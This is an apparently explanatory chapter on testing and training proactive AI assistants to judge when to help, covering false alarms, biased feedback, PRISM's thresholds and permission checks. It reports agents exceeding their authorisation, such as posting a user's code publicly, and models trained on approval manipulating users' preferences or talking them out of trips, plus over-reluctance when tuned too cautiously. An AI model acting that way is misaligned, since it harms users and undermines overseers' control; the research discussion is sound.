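Tests can also differ on whether an assistant should read a person's records. Pei and colleagues found that annotators accepted 59.0% of the interventions that only drew attention to something when the model had read the person's records first, and 40.8% when it hadn't. The gap narrowed to about nine points when they compared responses at the same moments. A literal test might count some of the same reading as an invasion of privacy. An assistant can't do well by both standards unless someone has said which records it may consult and for what purpose, so a test should state this in its set-up. Some limits can then go in a settings page or an earlier message instead of the prompt, since a real user might have written them there.

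### What a sound test needs

A realistic test should include long stretches when nothing needs doing. Suppose systems A and B watch the traveller through 1,000 moments instead of 100, with the same 20 needs. If they respond to those needs as before and their false alarm rates stay the same, A will raise about 12 false alarms and B will raise 147. B is then better only if a false alarm is less than about 0.07 times as bad as a missed need, whereas with 100 moments the limit was 0.82. The phone-record test, which had 215 routines and only 100 moments without a need, could therefore make an assistant that acts readily look much better than it would seem to someone who used it every day.

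A complete record of someone's day also lets researchers find moments when an assistant stayed silent but help would have been welcome. If the assistant is silent in 990 of 1,000 moments, researchers could show the person a random 100 of the 990 that evening and ask whether they would have welcomed help. If the person says yes to two, the best estimate is about 20 cases of missed help that day. But with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 70, so a useful estimate would need many days or many people.

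Tests of restraint should involve real people using their own mail, plans and money, because simulated users don't lose their train of thought when interrupted, and annotators don't have to live with a booking the assistant makes. To measure how often an assistant overreaches without putting real bank accounts at risk, a developer could connect it to real information, record what it would have done and block any action with outside effects. The person could then judge each proposed action. This would still miss how annoying an interruption is at the time, so researchers would have to test harmless suggestions live.

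Later outcomes matter because people may accept an offer and regret it, or ignore one that prompts them to act the next day. A micro-randomised trial can measure the effect of one more suggestion, but not how a talkative assistant affects someone's trust over months. To measure that, researchers could randomly give some people a more restrained version for the whole period, then compare how many bookings people in each group cancelled, what permissions they withdrew, and whether they had switched the assistant off. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out people's reactions and the cumulative effect of repeated interventions.

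Evaluators should count overreach separately. If one of system A's nine accepted offers was a booking it had no permission to make, its 90% acceptance rate would not show it. Ruling out rare overreach also takes a lot of testing. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overreached in 76 scenarios with a written limit, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%. A developer would need about 3,000 runs without overreach to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

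## Training restraint

Telling an assistant to offer only essential help doesn't work very well. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, gave several language models that instruction, most of them still made many unwanted offers. The researchers also trained two small models to do better, using a recipe that later systems have adapted:

1. They recorded what people did on their computers while coding, writing and going about daily life, including keystrokes, clipboard contents and web pages.
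2. They had GPT-4o invent further events in the style of the real ones.
3. Nine language models proposed tasks for each event. Three annotators accepted or refused each proposal, or said that the person needed no help at all.
4. They trained a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a proposal, on 1,640 of these annotated cases.
5. The reward model then stood in for the user while the researchers generated 6,790 training events, and they tuned the two agents on those events.

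The reward model agreed with the annotators in about 92% of 120 test cases. GPT-4o, which lacked this training, was a poor substitute for a user because it accepted every proposal made when the person needed nothing.

The tuned agents improved much less. Their false-alarm rate, which Lu and colleagues define as the share of offers that were unwanted, fell from 56% to 50% for one agent and from 62% to 50% for the other. When GPT-4o could revise its offers using the reward model's verdicts, its false-alarm rate fell from 52% to 45%, but the share of needs it met fell from 98% to 57%. After a negative verdict, it tended to offer nothing instead of finding a better suggestion. Letting it make three suggestions at once appeared to help more, but the test counted all three as a success if the person wanted any one of them.

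Later researchers collected better records. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and trained models to predict when someone would turn to a chatbot. A small Llama model got 57% of these predictions right without training, 62% after training on 741 synthetic examples and 74% after training on 741 real ones. The test used records from the same collection, which probably favoured the real examples. But the synthetic data also had unrealistic timing. People used chatbots in bursts, and the gaps between uses had a standard deviation about 8.4 times their mean. When a language model decided when to use a chatbot, the ratio was about 1.4.

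Real records of when people open a chatbot are also limited, because they cover only needs that people noticed and acted on. A model trained on them learns nothing about the traveller who never realised that the hotel was missing.

### What silence leaves out

Lu and colleagues could reward well-judged silence because annotators looked at each moment afterwards and said whether help was needed. An assistant in ordinary use sees much less:

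| | Person wanted help | Person didn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant spoke | Usually an acceptance | Usually a refusal |
| Assistant stayed silent | No response | No response |

The survey by Tang and colleagues calls this selective feedback. It makes unjustified silence much harder to correct than unjustified speech. Suppose travellers would accept a warning about transit visas half the time, and an assistant drops any kind of help after three refusals in a row. There is a one in eight chance that the first three travellers all refuse. The assistant then stops giving the warning and collects no more evidence that could correct the mistake. If it instead overrated a useless kind of help, refusals would soon reveal the error.

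Rewarding an assistant when people accept its suggestions can teach it to make the wrong ones. Suppose 90% of travellers accept a check-in link the day before a flight, but only 40% accept a visa warning, because the others already have a visa. An assistant trained to raise its acceptance rate will send the link and drop the warning, even though being turned back at a border is far worse than having to look for a link. If it is instead rewarded for the number of acceptances, with no penalty for refusals, it will send both, along with anything else somebody might accept.

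Rewarding acceptance also gives too much weight to agreeable people. Suppose one traveller accepts eight of ten suggestions out of politeness but finds only four useful, while another accepts only the four they find useful. The assistant has helped them equally, but it earns twice the reward for serving the first. It may learn to concentrate on agreeable people and neglect others who would benefit.

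An assistant can correct part of this bias if it sometimes chooses at random whether to speak and records the probability. Suppose there are 100 suitable moments for each kind of help, and it sends the link in 90 and the visa warning in 10. Travellers accept 81 links and 4 warnings, so the log shows an acceptance rate of 85%. Dividing each number of acceptances by the probability of speaking gives

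81 / 0.9 + 4 / 0.1 = 130

That is 65% of the 200 moments, the share of offers travellers would have accepted if the assistant had spoken every time. The estimate is fragile because each accepted warning counts ten times. Weighting can't help with moments when the assistant never speaks. The method estimates acceptance, so the polite traveller still counts too much, and it assumes that one offer doesn't affect how people respond to the next. Tang and colleagues would allow such experiments only where they are safe and ethical. That could include suggestions but not unrequested bookings.

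Simulation can supply the missing comparison. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) divides one AI agent's message into chunks and simulates how the conversation would continue if another agent interrupted after each one. Averaging the results gives an estimate of what each interruption would gain and how much communication it would save. The second agent then learns to decide after each chunk whether to interrupt. This works well for agents because a developer can rerun their conversations, but a developer can't rerun events in a person's life to see how a different choice would have turned out.

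### PRISM

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, February 2026) separates deciding whether to speak from composing an offer. The system estimates the probability that the person needs help (p_need) and the probability that they would accept the offer (p_accept). The developer sets values for the harm from a false alarm (C_FA) and the harm from missed help (C_FN).

Speaking does harm only if the person refuses, so its expected harm is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. Fu and colleagues take the expected harm of silence to be p_accept × p_need × C_FN. Speaking is the better choice when

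p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Suppose failing to offer needed help is twice as bad as making an unwanted offer. If the assistant is 90% sure that the traveller needs a hotel, it should offer one when the chance that the traveller will accept is at least 36%. If it is only 20% sure, the threshold rises to 71%.

The formula assumes that need and acceptance are independent, but they usually aren't. If people accepted help only when they needed it, p_accept would already include the probability of need, and the threshold should stay at one third regardless of p_need. The formula would then count doubts about need twice, and the assistant would offer help too rarely.

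There is also a discrepancy in the paper. An appendix gives a different threshold, which it describes as the one in the code and the one behind the reported results:

(p_need × C_FN) / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

This threshold rises with the probability that help is needed, so the assistant would hold back more when the need was more likely. In the hotel example, the threshold would be 29% when the assistant is 20% sure of the need and 64% when it is 90% sure. Unless the appendix is mistaken, PRISM's results are not evidence for the formula in the main text.

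PRISM makes a quick estimate first and reasons at greater length only if p_accept is within 0.1 of the threshold, which means between 26% and 46% for a threshold of 36%. About 11% of cases fell in this band. Quick estimates alone gave a false-alarm rate of 28.9%, and lengthy reasoning in every case gave 24.8%. Reasoning only near the threshold gave a surprisingly lower rate, 21.2%, and used 22% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. Widening the band to 0.15 raised the rate to 25.4%, so some of the advantage may come from a lucky choice of width.

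### How PRISM is trained

To train PRISM, Fu and colleagues had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, go through the whole procedure on recorded events. They scored each of its decisions as

R = y_accept − (q_need − y_need)² − (q_accept − y_accept)²

Here q_need and q_accept are the large model's probabilities, and y_need and y_accept are 1 or 0 depending on the correct answer. The last term applies only when the large model predicted a need. An accepted offer with estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.95. A refused offer when no help was needed, with estimates of 0.8 and 0.7, scores −1.13.

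The researchers kept the 1,800 highest-scoring examples, less than a third of the training set, and tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on them. If y_accept is 0 when the large model correctly stays silent, those examples score 0, while an accepted offer can score 1. The ranking would then favour examples of speaking, even though the aim is to teach restraint. Choosing the best examples of speech and silence separately would avoid this.

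Finally, they adjusted the small model's probabilities to match outcomes better. This matters because a threshold that varies with need works badly when the probabilities are inaccurate. Before any training, Qwen3-8B did better with a fixed threshold of 0.5 than with a varying one.

This table compares the finished system with others on Lu and colleagues' 233 real test cases:

| System | Unwanted share of offers | Share of needs met |
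|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' best agent | 50.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B without PRISM | 26.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the large model | 27.6% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 22.9% | 98.9% |

The fall in the false-alarm rate from 50.2% to 22.9% overstates what PRISM added. Qwen3-8B already had far fewer false alarms than the older agent, though it also missed about a quarter of needs. The scoring methods also differed. The older agent's published scores came from Lu and colleagues' reward model, while Fu and colleagues used a majority vote of three language models. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is fairer and shows a reduction of 4.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the three judges, but human experts also found fewer false alarms with PRISM (25.9% against 29.7%).

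Both probabilities were necessary. The false-alarm rate was 62.5% using acceptance alone and 29.1% using need alone. Fu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to people accepting useful suggestions that come at a bad time. A developer can also change the assistant's behaviour without retraining it, by changing how heavily missed help counts relative to a false alarm. When the researchers counted missed help as slightly less bad than a false alarm instead of four times as bad, false alarms fell from 29.6% to 23.2%, and the share of needs met fell from 100% to 89.6%.

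### Silence, questions and private work

Training on examples of silence can make a model too quiet. *When2Speak* (2026) taught a model when to join a group conversation. After learning from labelled examples, the model interrupted in 4.4% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, but missed 52.1% of those when it should have spoken. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more common. The reward penalised false interruptions, but gave partial credit for speaking slightly early and a bonus for the right kind of contribution. Missed moments fell to about 20%, and false interruptions rose to about 20%.

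Whether the second model is better depends on how often people need help. If a traveller needs help in 20 of 100 moments, it is better as long as a miss is at least twice as bad as an unnecessary interruption. If the traveller needs help in 20 of 1,000 moments, a miss would have to be about 24 times as bad. A developer who trains an assistant on conversations where help is often needed may therefore produce one that interrupts too often in daily use.

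Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask reduces the burden on users more than telling it to ask sparingly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* measured this burden by counting questions, with extra weight for unclear or unnecessary ones. The instruction reduced it by 16%, while a limit of one to three questions per task reduced it by 36–73%. Under the limit, agents kept 86–94% of their total reward but only 49–80% of the gain from asking, because they could get much of the reward without asking.

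The researchers also had each agent check its questions against a record of what the user had already said, then approve, improve or block each one before sending it. This reduced the burden by another 13% and removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike. None of this required retraining, so it is sensible to try first. But the agents sometimes mistook options on a product page for the shopper's preferences and blocked questions they should have allowed. An assistant could make the same mistake by reading "breakfast included" on a hotel's website and deciding that the traveller wants breakfast.

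An assistant can also avoid interrupting by working in the background. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, which uses the time between a person's messages to predict what they will ask next. It scores each predicted need from 0 to 100 on relevance, missing knowledge, added value and timeliness, and researches those that average at least 60. It can present the result immediately, save it for a later reply or store it without mentioning it.

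In 200 simulated conversations, ProAct reduced the turns needed to cover everything essential from 8.1 to 6.9. The simulated person had to ask 11.7% fewer questions, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. Background research without predictions reduced turns by only 0.9%, so the benefit came from predicting the right needs and not just from doing more work. However, Hu and colleagues built the conversations around predictable chains of needs, such as asking how to join a pension plan after learning what an employer contributes, and real conversations are probably less predictable.

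Private work could also help with selective feedback. If an assistant predicts that the traveller needs a hotel, prepares a list and says nothing, it can check later whether the traveller looked for one, which gives it some evidence even when it stays silent. This would still miss needs the traveller never noticed, and the assistant needs permission to read the traveller's mail and searches.

### Learning to stay within permission

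An assistant that knows when help is welcome may still take actions nobody authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of overreach. In one, a person asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and lets it consult a forum, but the agent posts some of the person's code there under their name. Across four models, agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

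More reasoning made almost no difference: agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. They were only slightly more careful when overreach would do direct harm, overstepping in 17.9% of those runs compared with 20.8% of the others. The researchers suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of what someone asked for. Agents that consulted the person before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking probably helped, since the simulated person refused proposals that went too far, but agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways.

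The reward in training could be part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues' OVERACT study of unnecessary access to private data applies the same kind of threshold to each tool call, based on how bad each kind of error is. If leaving out a necessary call is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary one, an agent should make any call with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. A reward based only on whether the agent finished the task has no penalty for extra calls, so the threshold falls to zero. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and haven't shown that it explains what happens inside the models. Still, it suggests a simple change to training, subtracting some reward each time the agent accesses private data unnecessarily.

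The paper also tests a method that needs no training. The model justifies each planned call by referring to the request, and a filter removes calls without a good justification before they run. This reduced unnecessary exposure of personal data by 43%. Most of the reduction came from the filter, and writing justifications without it helped much less.

*Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains the model itself to write out a comparison between what a task requires and what the user may see, then either answer or refuse. The training examples include users with permission to see everything the task requires, users with permission to see only part of it, and outsiders with access only to public information. The method covers access to data, but a developer could adapt it to cover what an agent may do for its user. For example, the same request to book a hotel could appear once with permission to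 spend money and once without. Training needs both versions because a model trained only on refusals might learn to refuse all hotel bookings.

### Judgement and fixed checks

Training works better than fixed checks for questions that have no precise rule. Nobody can list every situation in which a traveller would welcome a reminder, or every meaning of "sort out Lisbon". A fixed check can confirm that an assistant may read mail, but it will have difficulty distinguishing a flight confirmation from a sister's letter. The model should therefore judge whether the person needs something, when to mention it, how to phrase it and whether a request is clear enough to act on.

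Fixed checks are better than training for controlling when an assistant spends money, deletes things, writes to other people or uses a permission after it has expired. These actions are easier to recognise, and the person can change a check immediately. If the traveller withdraws permission to book hotels, the assistant has to stop right away, and nobody can retrain a model that quickly. A check also stays the same when the model learns from new feedback.

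Relying on only one of these would be a mistake. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day that need permission and oversteps in 1% of them, or once every five days. A check that stops 90% of these mistakes reduces that to one every 50 days, if the check is no more likely to fail on the actions the agent gets wrong. That assumption is optimistic, since an ambiguous request can mislead both the agent and the check, as with the model that reviews Codex's requests.

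Developers should also measure the model with the check turned off, in a test environment where overreach does no harm. Otherwise a good check could hide the model's constant attempts to exceed its permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues built their test this way, leaving the unauthorised action available to see whether the agent took it. Developers could also use attempts blocked in real use as training examples of what not to try.

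### When trained restraint fails

Simulated users are more patient than real ones and answer a tenth question as readily as the first. The way a developer writes them can also reverse a result. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, reviewing questions raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when the agent could ask one question and simulated users revealed only what it asked about. With the original instructions for simulated users, the same review lowered its reward by 2.5 points. The researchers don't know which kind of user is more realistic, so they recommend testing with both. A developer could also make simulated users become curt or stop answering after several interruptions, and use data from real people to set the number.

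A developer who tries to make an AI less eager to help can easily make it too reluctant. When Fu and colleagues deliberately skewed PRISM's probabilities towards pessimism, 11% of its offers were unwanted, but it met only 37% of needs. The researchers also warn that the threshold shouldn't apply to critical security warnings, which a person may need even if they usually dismiss them.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between tasks. On writing tasks, which were scarce in its training data, PRISM's false alarm rate rose from 25.2% to 28.6%. Adjusting its probabilities reduced the rate to 26.6%. Differences between people may matter more. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that each of two travellers needs a hotel and 50% sure that each would accept a suggestion. With the earlier values, the threshold for the first traveller is 36%, so the assistant should speak. If the second traveller minds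 interruptions three times as much, their threshold is 63%, so it should stay silent. A traveller's tolerance can also change as a deadline approaches, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM treats it as constant.

An assistant could learn a separate threshold for each person, but this would be slow because it gets feedback only on the offers it makes. Someone who refuses the first few offers will get fewer afterwards, and so will have fewer chances to show that they would welcome some of them. It would be better for the assistant to let people set the threshold themselves and occasionally ask them whether it makes too few offers.

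An assistant may influence a person's later opinion of its choices, so waiting for that opinion may not solve the problem of hasty acceptances. Models trained on simulated users' approval have learned to talk users out of trips that couldn't be booked. If a company rewards a hotel assistant when travellers say, six months later, that they are happy with its choices, the assistant can earn that reward by finding better hotels or by getting travellers used to the ones it tends to choose.

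To tell these apart, the company could randomly give some travellers an assistant that keeps suggesting a wide range of hotels and others one that narrows the range as it learns. After six months, it could show both groups the same list and ask which hotels appeal to them. If the second group liked the hotels their assistant had favoured more than the first group did, the assistant would have produced some of the approval it was rewarded for. The company could then stop using that approval as a reward and rely more on what travellers said they wanted before using the assistant.
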